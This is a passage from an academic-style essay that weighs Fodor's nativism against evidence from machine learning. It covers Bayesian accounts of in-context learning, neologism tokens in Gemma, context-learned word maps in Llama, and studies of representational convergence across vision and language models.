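The green circle fits both tasks, so it doesn't change the odds. The red circle is nine times as probable if "flurg" means green, so it multiplies the odds in favour of green by nine, and the green square multiplies them by nine again. Xie and colleagues prove more generally that, as the number of examples grows, the probability of the wrong tasks approaches zero and the predictions become as good as possible. This holds provided that each example carries enough information to outweigh how unusual the prompt is as text.

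This is confirming a hypothesis in Fodor's sense, or at least it gives the same results. The model starts with the possible meanings of "flurg" and uses evidence to choose one. The account applies to a single model with a single prompt, unlike the Bayesian readings of training, where the posterior existed only across many runs. The sum includes only tasks from pretraining, and Xie and colleagues' proof depends on the assumption that the correct task is one of them.

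Xie and colleagues tested the idea on artificial documents. Each document came from one of five sources, which differed in how likely each token was to follow another. They call the sources "concepts", but the sources are closer to styles of text than to concepts in Fodor's sense. With 64 examples of ten tokens each, the trained networks answered correctly 60 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the network and the size of the vocabulary. In-context learning failed when the examples came from five new sources. It also failed in networks trained on only one source, or on random sequences containing every possible transition.

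The failure on new sources fits the nativist view. But if learning from a prompt is choosing among known hypotheses, we still need to explain how the learner got those hypotheses. In this case, the networks acquired the five familiar sources through gradient descent rather than having them innately.

Real models also probably do not follow Bayes' rule closely. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the cards in the "flurg" example does not affect the final probabilities. But in Xie and colleagues' own experiments, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 per cent, as it had in the language model GPT-3.

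*AutoElicit* (2024) describes another study's argument that language models are not Bayesian because they violate the martingale property. Under this property, a learner's current probability must equal the probability it expects, on average, to have after the next piece of evidence. In the example, green has a probability of 0.25 before the label on the red circle. The label has a 30 per cent chance of raising this to 0.75 and a 70 per cent chance of lowering it to about 0.04, giving a weighted average of 0.25. A learner that violates this property may still be choosing among familiar tasks, but the formula then only approximates how it chooses.

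### Tasks that were not in training

Raventós and colleagues tested whether a model can learn a task from its prompt when its training did not include that task. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers. To produce each output, they multiplied eight inputs by the corresponding numbers, added the results and added random noise. A prompt contained up to 16 examples from one task, and a transformer had to predict each output. The researchers trained transformers on different numbers of tasks, then tested them on new tasks.

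They compared the transformers with two ideal predictors. One is given the exact set of training tasks and averages their predictions, giving more weight to tasks that fit the prompt. The other, ridge regression, allows the task to be any list of numbers.

The difference is easy to see with one secret number instead of eight. Suppose the training tasks were multiplying by 1 and multiplying by 3, and the prompt contains 1 → 1.8 and 2 → 3.6. The correct output for a new input of 3 is then 5.4. With the noise level from the experiment, the first predictor becomes nearly certain that the task is multiplying by 1, and predicts 3.0. Ridge regression estimates the secret number as

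(1 × 1.8 + 2 × 3.6) / (1² + 2² + 0.25) = 1.71,

where 0.25 allows for noise, and predicts 5.1. More examples would bring its prediction closer to 5.4, while the first predictor would stay at 3.0.

Transformers trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the predictor that knows only the training tasks, and did badly on new ones. With more training tasks, they behaved more like ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more examples of the same tasks made the transformer more like the predictor that knows only those tasks. Above the threshold, it made the transformer more like ridge regression, although this left its training error higher than it could have been.

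The threshold roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the length of the secret list, from 8 to 16 and then to 32. This growth is slow compared with that of the volume of possible tasks, which grows exponentially with the length of the list. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Stronger weight decay also lowered the threshold.

The threshold may not be permanent. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found that even transformers trained on many tasks slowly drifted towards the specialised predictor. They argue that training favours the general method at first because it is simpler, but that memorising the training tasks eventually gives better predictions on them. Their equation, which has three adjustable numbers, accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in the transformers' predictions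 on the regression task. It also implies that the drift takes disproportionately longer as the number of tasks grows, and might never finish if the two methods give nearly the same answers. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) likewise presents a theory in which the general solution comes first, lasts longer when the tasks are more diverse, and is then replaced by the specialised one.

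A model need not choose among tasks it remembers from training. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that varied training can enable a model to generalise to tasks that have zero probability under the training distribution. If that distribution were the prior, Bayes' rule would still assign these tasks zero probability after any amount of evidence, because it multiplies the evidence by the prior.

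A nativist can answer that the new tasks were not very new. Every task in Raventós and colleagues' experiment was a linear rule with eight numbers, and the prompt only supplied the numbers. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models may fail to learn mappings outside the family they trained on, and may instead select mechanisms that pretraining already supports. The nativist's answer seems fair about expressive power. Ridge regression can be described as Bayesian updating over all possible lists of eight numbers, and Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on what one assumes about the prior.

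But a learner can get the Bayesian answer without representing any of the hypotheses. In another of Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, each prompt was a series of balls drawn from an urn with an unknown mixture of colours. Suppose there are eight colours, every mixture is equally likely beforehand, and four of the first ten balls are red. The Bayesian probability that the next ball is red is (4 + 1)/(10 + 8), or 28 per cent. This is an average over infinitely many possible urns, but a learner can calculate it just by counting the balls and doing one division. The equation's close fit doesn't show how the transformers calculate their predictions, but if they do something similar, Fodor's charge of circularity doesn't apply, for the same reason as with the Bayesian readings of training.

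### A map of familiar words

The prompt can also change how a model represents words it already knows. Park and colleagues placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", at random on a four-by-four grid. They generated a long walk from word to neighbouring word and gave it to the language model Llama-3.1-8B, with no description of the grid. They averaged the model's activity for each word over the last 50 words and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they differed most. The plot had no clear order early in the walk, but with enough context the words formed a recognisable grid.

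The same happened with words arranged in a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as one would expect from their meanings, but in a later layer they were at nearly opposite points, as they were on the ring.

To measure the change, Park and colleagues added up the squared distances between the representations of neighbouring words, a total called the Dirichlet energy. Suppose four words form a ring, and their representations sit in order at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. Each pair of neighbours contributes 1, so the total is 4. Swapping two adjacent words puts two pairs of neighbours on the diagonals and raises the total to 6. In Llama, the energy reached its lowest point shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly.

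They also tested whether the model uses the map. They changed the activity for the last word in the walk to match that of another word along the two or three main directions. If the model uses the map, it should then predict a neighbour of that other word. The table gives the percentage of cases in which its top prediction was such a neighbour.

| Arrangement | No change | Random change | Two directions | Three directions |
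|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 20 | 17 | 61 | 77 |
| Square grid | 17 | 16 | 57 | 68 |
| Hexagonal grid | 7 | 6 | 30 | 42 |

The map therefore affects the predictions but does not fully account for them. It also doesn't erase the words' earlier meanings. When the researchers arranged the days of the week in a ring in shuffled order, the two main directions still represented the ordinary week, and the next two represented the new ring. The model's predictions followed the ordinary week at first and switched to the new order as the context grew.

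*Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) reports Andy Arditi's objection that induction heads explain the whole effect. This is plausible, because if the model adds a little information about each word's neighbours to that word's activity, words that keep appearing together will become more alike. Over a long walk, this could pull neighbours together and produce a map, although nothing in the model would represent the grid as a whole. Park and colleagues had compared the model's accuracy with that of a perfect copier and found that the curves did not match, but an imperfect copier might fit better.

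Kowalyshyn and colleagues gave Llama a prompt that alternated between a walk on a grid and a walk on a ring, using the same 16 words. When the two were mixed evenly, they found both arrangements in the model's activity, in separate sets of directions. They would have expected simple copying to produce a single blend. They also inserted the activity from the end of a grid prompt into a ring prompt. The model then favoured neighbours on the grid, including pairs that had never been adjacent in the ring prompt. Copying could still explain this second result, because those pairs had been adjacent in the prompt that the inserted activity came from. They conclude that the model probably uses both copying and some representation of the overall structure.

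For Fodor, it would matter more whether the model can use the map in other thoughts. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) found that models mostly can't. The paper tested four open models, which formed maps like Llama's and continued the walk well. The models did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to name the next word in their reply, even though their maps were just as good.

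In a harder test, the models saw the walk, then examples of a rule such as replacing each word with the one two places below it, and had to apply the rule to a new word. Their best accuracy was about 40 per cent, on the smaller grid. Some scored above 75 per cent when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so the rule itself wasn't the main problem. In a follow-up test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which can reason in writing before they answer, had some success with words arranged in a line but almost none with grids. With the coordinates, both versions of Gemini tested scored close to 100 per cent. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

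If a model can use the map only to continue the walk, the map resembles what Fodor called a skill. The model has learned which words follow which, but it can't combine this with "two places below" to answer a question. Even a model that could do so might have gained only a belief rather than a new concept. Someone who learns the seating plan for a dinner doesn't need a new concept of any of the guests. Similarly, the prompt gives "apple" a new position, but the model probably already knew about grids and rings.

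### One new word, with everything else frozen

Researchers can also add a new token to a language model and train only that token's input vector. This is an intermediate case because gradient descent learns the vector, but all the weights that process it stay fixed.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, did this with Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. Suppose the new word is "flurg" and should mean "one sentence long". Each training example paired a question and a request for a flurg answer with a one-sentence reply. The training program adjusted the vector for "flurg" to make such replies more likely than Gemma's usual ones. The 2,100 examples used 700 questions. On 100 new questions, asking for a flurg answer cut the average reply from about 43 sentences to about two.

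The researchers trained words for seven such properties. They also asked Gemma what each new word meant, had another model summarise Gemma's replies as an instruction, and gave Gemma that instruction instead of the word. The table shows how far each method moved Gemma from its usual behaviour (0 per cent) towards that of the training examples (100 per cent).

| Property of the answers | New word | Gemma's description | Best one-word synonym |
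|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Flattering | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Wrong | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Full of the word "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Average of all seven | 92 | 83 | 39 |

Ten examples in the prompt worked much worse than the trained word for Gemma, but they worked quite well for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. So a fixed set of weights may be able to respond to a concept that a short prompt doesn't elicit.

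The nativist will say that the new word only names a point that was already there. Gemma's frozen weights determine how it would respond to any possible vector, and training found one that produces short answers. In an early trial, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for the new word it had learned for one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for a "lack answer", its replies fell from about 43 sentences to 16 on average. Evidently "lack" already had some of the same effect before training began, though no English speaker would have guessed that it did.

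The descriptions support the same conclusion. If an instruction in ordinary English has nearly the same effect as the new word, the word may be shorthand for a compound, as BACHELOR is on the traditional view. The researchers also produced the training examples by giving a stronger model instructions in English, so all seven properties had descriptions from the start. The shorthand reading fits *Concept Tokens* (2026) even better, because its new vector was trained on definitions.

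A model's poor description of a word doesn't show that the word's content is new. Gemma's description of its word for "full of the word 'like'" was poor, but English can describe that property easily. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found that a model asked about a new word occasionally answered with more made-up words.

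*Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) treats a new token as a combination of existing ones by writing its vector as a weighted sum of theirs. This sum doesn't necessarily define the new token. Models usually have far more tokens than there are numbers in each vector, so almost any vector is a weighted sum of existing ones, including a random vector that means nothing. The sum might give positive weight to "submarine" and negative weight to "cheese" even if neither is part of what the new word means.

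The case for calling the new word a primitive symbol is stronger. Like Weiskopf's RAZOR, it enters the model's processing as a single item, without a description attached. It can also combine with other words. Hewitt and colleagues found that Gemma could follow requests that joined two of the new words, or negated one, even when training had used only one form of request. This is a modest version of the BROWN COW test. But a new symbol can have content the model could already represent, and this is probably true of the words for the seven simple properties.

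Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. This case is harder for the nativist to explain, because the property is difficult to describe in terms of what the answers are like. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time with the new word, compared with 28 per cent with a prompt containing five examples. Hewitt and colleagues had trained the word together with words for short answers and for answers with many numbers, and they suggest that it picked up part of its meaning from short answers that were also probable. The training data included requests for combinations of the three, so Gemma's success with combinations here is weaker evidence that the words compose.

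Gemma could read the new words but not write them, because the researchers left them out of its output vocabulary. It could respond to a request for a flurg answer, but it couldn't use "flurg" in its written reasoning.

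## Why separately trained networks form similar features

Three copies of NETtalk that started from different random weights grouped the sounds of English in nearly the same way, and networks that learn to add tend to form circular representations. Something besides the starting weights must help determine which features a network learns. It could be the network's design, its training data, its task, or the structure of the world that the data come from. The source matters because of Fodor's 2008 suggestion about attractors. Networks that keep arriving at the same categories might be settling into attractors that existed before any experience.

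### Comparing networks with different units

In 1992 Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore argued that nobody could tell whether two networks represent things in the same way. They were criticising Churchland's view that a pattern of activity gets its meaning from its position among other patterns, so that similar concepts are nearby points in the same space. For two networks to share a space, they argued, the spaces would need the same dimensions with the same meanings, but the theory was supposed to explain sameness of meaning. A network with three hidden units and one with ten don't even have the same number of dimensions.

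In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) compare networks using the distances between patterns within each network, so the networks' dimensions don't need to match. For example, a network with two hidden units can be compared with one that has three when both receive the same three colour patches.

| Patch | Activity in network A | Activity in network B |
|---|---|---|
| Crimson | 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 |
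| Scarlet | 0, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 |
| Green | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 |

We can measure the distance between two patches within each network, although subtracting a row of B from a row of A makes no sense. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the patches' activities. For crimson and green in A, it is √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
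|---|---|---|
| Crimson and scarlet | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Crimson and green | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Scarlet and green | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The correlation between the two columns of distances is 0.99, so the networks arrange the patches in almost the same way. Swapping the scarlet and green patterns in B would lower the correlation to −0.68. Rotating all the patterns in a network, or doubling their size, would not change the correlation.

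Laakso and Cottrell applied this to the colour networks that Shea later discussed. The networks sorted 627 samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. In the first experiment, all the networks had three hidden units, but the samples came in four different codes. Five networks trained on the same code from different random weights always had correlations above 0.87. Three of the codes represented the light readings, and networks trained on different ones of these had correlations above 0.8. The fourth code just numbered the samples in a list sorted by colour, and its networks matched the others somewhat less well.

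In a second experiment, the networks had between three and ten hidden units. Within each code, the average correlation between networks was 0.934, although their hidden layers had little correlation with the inputs (about 0.2 to 0.3). Between the two codes in this experiment, the correlation was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think this was probably because they trained these networks for less time.

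The result for different numbers of units is strong, but the result for different codes is weaker, because the three codes that gave the best agreement were already correlated with one another at about 0.6 or more before training. All the networks also had the same five correct answers, so their agreement could come as much from the task as from anything about colour.

### Whether similar distances mean similar contents

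Churchland took these results as a decisive answer to the challenge. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that he had confused neural space, whose dimensions are the activities of neurons, with semantic space, whose dimensions are properties that things can have, such as hardness. Finding that two brains are in similar states does not show that the states have similar contents, and Churchland had given no argument for inferring the second from the first.

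They also argued that contents can differ even when one space fits inside another. Suppose your concept ROCK and mine match on hardness, colour and weight, but your space also has a dimension for being alive, and you think rocks are livelier than turtles. It is doubtful that our concepts are still similar. Even a good measure of similarity might not be enough for psychology. An imitation diamond is very similar to a diamond, but someone who wants a diamond won't be satisfied with the imitation.

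The correlation method has a defence against the first point, because it compares the networks' responses to the same samples and so doesn't depend only on the shape of the space. Two networks would not match if one arranged colours the way the other arranged sounds. But the method then relies partly on causal links to the world. Fodor and Lepore had asked why, if such links can give a dimension its content, they shouldn't also give DOG its content, whatever its position in a space.

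Their reply seems right about content, but it doesn't weaken the evidence about learning. If networks with different units repeatedly arrange colours in the same way, that needs an explanation whether or not the arrangement amounts to a set of concepts.

### Vision models and language models

The best-known modern evidence comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which compares networks trained on different data for different purposes. It proposes that such networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

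The researchers mostly used a measure called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. To compare a vision model with a language model, they took a set of captioned photographs. For each photograph, they found the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly, and the ten other captions that the language model represented as closest to the photograph's own caption. If three of those captions belonged to photographs among the ten, the overlap was 0.3. The final score was the average over all the photographs.

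Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more alike than those that did badly. Language models that were better at predicting text also matched vision models better, although they had trained only on text. The match was still limited. When tested on 1,024 pairs of photographs and captions, the best-matched language and vision models shared only 16% of their nearest neighbours, the items a model represents as most similar to a given one. This is well above the 1% or so expected by chance, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a major difference.

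"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) offers three explanations for why networks converge on similar representations. Each additional task rules out some ways of representing the data, so networks that do many tasks have fewer left. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And networks are biased toward simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

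They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised case. Some networks learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time or were picked at random. In the best solution, the similarity of two patterns is, up to a constant,

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ],

where P(a, b) is the probability of the two observations occurring together. For example, if beaches and boats each appear 10 per cent of the time and appear together 4 per cent of the time, the similarity is log(0.04/0.01), or about 1.39. If every event produced exactly one image and exactly one description, images of beaches and boats would occur together exactly as often as their descriptions. A vision model and a language model would then learn the same similarities, although neither had ever received the other's data.

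Real images and descriptions don't pair up like this. A photograph can have many captions, and, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge, a picture can't easily show a belief in freedom of speech. They found that the overlap rose when captions were more detailed, as one would expect from the argument.

### How much of the agreement is real

A similarity score can be high for reasons unrelated to shared features. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, studied this for several measures, including centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities among items and gives 1 for a perfect match. For two sets of unrelated random numbers, the simplest version of CKA gives roughly d/(n + d), where d is the number of units and n the number of items. With 1,024 units and 1,024 items, the score would be about 0.5. Larger models have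 more units, so their scores can rise without real convergence. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

To correct for both effects, the researchers shuffled the captions many times and measured how far the real score exceeded the scores for shuffled pairs. The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models' representations become more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

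In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) think the correction may have removed too much. In one family of language models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85, and they could predict this drop from properties of the individual models. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, the trend in CKA with language-model size did not reverse. They therefore consider it an open question whether models also converge on the overall arrangement.

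Another problem is that 1,024 photographs is a small set. If it contains only one other car, both models may pick that car as the nearest neighbour of a car because nothing closer is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) enlarged the set to 15 million pairs, and the overlap for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With so many options, a vision model might find a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model might find a caption about the same make of car. Agreement between two vision models, or between two language models, did not fall in this way.

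Shi and colleagues reply that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, because ten neighbours out of 15 million cover a much smaller region than ten out of 1,024. The overlap stays fairly stable if the number of neighbours grows with the set. But the two results are compatible, because vision and language models both place cars near other cars but differ in which cars they place closest together.

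Koepke and colleagues also found that, among newer language models, better models no longer matched vision models more closely. This result may depend on the captions. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) measured how much 21 language models overlapped with a vision model, and compared this overlap with each language model's score on a broad test of knowledge. The correlation was 0.46 with short, noisy captions from Wikipedia and 0.66 with careful captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after another model had cut the careful captions to a tenth of their length. Skill at mathematics had no significant correlation with overlap, perhaps because solving equations depends less on knowing what things look like.

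Better captions also raised the overlap from about 0.14 to above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. The shared part seems fairly small. Herbst and colleagues found that about 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement, while the language models' layers had between 1,536 and 5,120.

### Translation without a dictionary

If two models arrange the same texts in the same way, we should be able to translate between their patterns without knowing which patterns match. Similarly, if two unlabelled maps show the same irregularly spaced towns but one map is rotated, only one rotation will make them fit.

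*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a method for translating between different models' embeddings, the lists of numbers they use to represent texts. The method learns to map embeddings into a common space and out again, with no examples of matching pairs. In two tests, the translated embedding was closest to the correct text 99 and 95 per cent of the time. The correct text's average rank among the candidates was about 1.2, where 1 is perfect. Without translation, its average rank was over 4,000.

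The ranking matters because translations can all be fairly close to the correct embeddings and still fail to distinguish one text from another. In one test, an alternative method's translations had an average similarity of 0.85 to the correct embeddings, nearly as high as the new method's 0.87, but the alternative method almost never picked out the correct text.

Matching individual texts takes much finer agreement than Koepke and colleagues found between images and captions. But all the models in these tests process text, so they could agree because their training data, designs or tasks are similar. Their agreement is strong evidence that convergence happens, though it does little to establish the cause.

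### The same answers from different features

Networks can also give the same answers with different internal arrangements. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), two image classifiers with the same design, trained on the same photographs, performed about equally well, but one placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The networks had only two dimensions for arranging ten categories, which probably made such differences more likely. In a separate experiment with artificial data, wider networks were more alike internally.

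*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) challenges the assumption that better performance brings better representations. It proposes that gradient descent tends to produce "fractured" representations, which split related information across unconnected parts of the network. These parts also become entangled with others that should be independent. For example, a network that draws faces might have separate machinery for each eye, so changing one leaves the other unchanged, while the machinery for the left eye also affects the hair. Its pictures could still look perfect. Koepke and colleagues cite this work as showing that networks can behave alike even when their internal representations differ.

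If a task allowed only one good set of features, two networks that did it equally well would have to share them. The truck example shows that sorting ten kinds of photograph allows more than one good set. Huh and colleagues can defend the explanation based on tasks by replying that harder and more varied tasks leave fewer options, but even if this prediction is right, it does not guarantee that only one option will remain.

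Sparse autoencoders trained on the same network can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with its closest counterpart in the other, and counted it as shared if the two autoencoders used similar directions both to detect it and to write it. The autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their features for a small language model and 30 per cent for the much larger Llama 3 8B. When nine autoencoders were trained on the small model, about 35 per cent of each one's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had sensible labels, such as abbreviated country names in citations of court cases.

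But both autoencoders in each pair analysed the same language model, so their disagreement shows that one model's activity can be divided into features in many ways, not that separately trained models have different features. A list of features from an autoencoder is therefore a poor basis for comparing two models. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating such a list as a useful way of dividing up the activity, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

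Agreement between networks can be misleading too. Suppose every dog in a set of test photographs is on grass and every cat is on a sofa. A network that recognises animals and a network that recognises backgrounds could then group the photographs in the same way. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that mistakenly inferring similar mechanisms from similar patterns may explain some contradictory results in comparisons between networks and brains. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) relates the problem to Fodor's question about what makes a mental symbol represent zebras rather than zebras-or-horses-in-bad-light. It argues that without an answer, researchers studying convergence may mistake a spurious correlation for a shared representation.

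### Design, data, task or world

The possible explanations for convergence lead to different predictions. If the design fixes the attractors in advance, as a nativist might say, networks with the same design should form the same features from different data. If the features come from regularities in the data, as an empiricist would expect, changing those regularities should affect the features more than changing the design does. If the task determines the features, networks trained on the same pictures for different tasks should form different features.

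The structure of the world is harder to separate from the data, because a network has access to the world only through data. The best test is to compare networks whose data have almost nothing in common except the things they are about. That makes the agreement between vision and language models interesting, even though it is coarse.

Researchers have made several of these comparisons, though seldom with everything else held constant.

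| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hidden units (Laakso and Cottrell) | Colour samples and task | Average correlation of 0.934 |
| Training photographs, objects or scenes (Lenc and Vedaldi) | Type of network | Layers largely interchangeable, early ones most |
| Number of faces in the training pictures (Baek and colleagues) | Type of network | Face units more selective with added faces, less with few or none |
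| Whether the networks had been trained (*Convergence Without Understanding*) | The language models' designs | CKA of 0.864 before training, 0.612 after |

In an experiment that Huh and colleagues describe, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a simple trainable connection, a technique called stitching. If the combined network works well, the second network can evidently use the first one's features. A network trained on ImageNet's photographs of objects could be joined to one trained on photographs of places with little loss of performance. Both sets of photographs contain edges, textures and shadows, so an empiricist can explain this result as easily as a nativist can. The later layers were less interchangeable, which suggests that more specialised features depend more on the data.

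The experiment with faces is more direct because it changed how often a category occurred but kept the type of network the same. Its result counts against the idea that a network's design alone fixes a category and experience merely activates it. Saxe and colleagues' theory also counts against this idea, because it implies that a network first learns whichever distinctions are strongest in its data.

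Design still affects how similar networks become. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) compared well-known vision models and found that architecture family was the main predictor of their similarity. Attention-based models closely resembled one another, even though some were trained on labelled photographs and others on captioned ones. Convolutional networks formed a separate, looser group. The models were not all trained on the same data, which may explain part of this division.

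The nativist's most striking evidence comes from *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which reports that language models were more alike before training than after it. The paper concludes that shared design accounts for a substantial part of their similarity and that learning makes the models diverge. But networks can be alike before training without having any categories in common. The study of random transformers showed that random layers tend to preserve differences already in the input. Two untrained models could therefore both represent two sentences as similar simply because the sentences have most of their words in common. That similarity would come from the input, and training would have to change how the models represent sentences to group them by anything else.

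The evidence on tasks is also mixed. In another stitching study that Huh and colleagues cite, networks trained without labels closely matched networks trained with labels, so some quite different tasks lead to compatible features. But *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), a study of 64 vision models, concludes that the training objective determines how reliably the similarity between two models carries over from one set of pictures to another. It adds that objective, data, design and size are often correlated across existing models, so their effects are hard to separate.

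People are another common cause of similar features. They choose what to photograph, what to write about and what to mention in a caption. A vision model and a language model might both separate dogs from wolves because the world contains two kinds of animal, or because people take and describe pictures of their pets. Huh and colleagues also note that researchers often aim for systems that resemble human beings, which could make models converge on human categories even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

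NETtalk would allow a cleaner test than any of these comparisons. Researchers could invent a language with the same letters and sounds, but with spelling rules that depend on two arbitrary classes of sounds instead of on vowels and consonants. They would also have to replace the output code, which already comes close to marking which sounds are vowels. If networks of the same design still separated vowels from consonants, the design would be the likely cause. If they separated the two arbitrary classes instead, and networks of other designs did the same, the regularities in the data would be a much better explanation.
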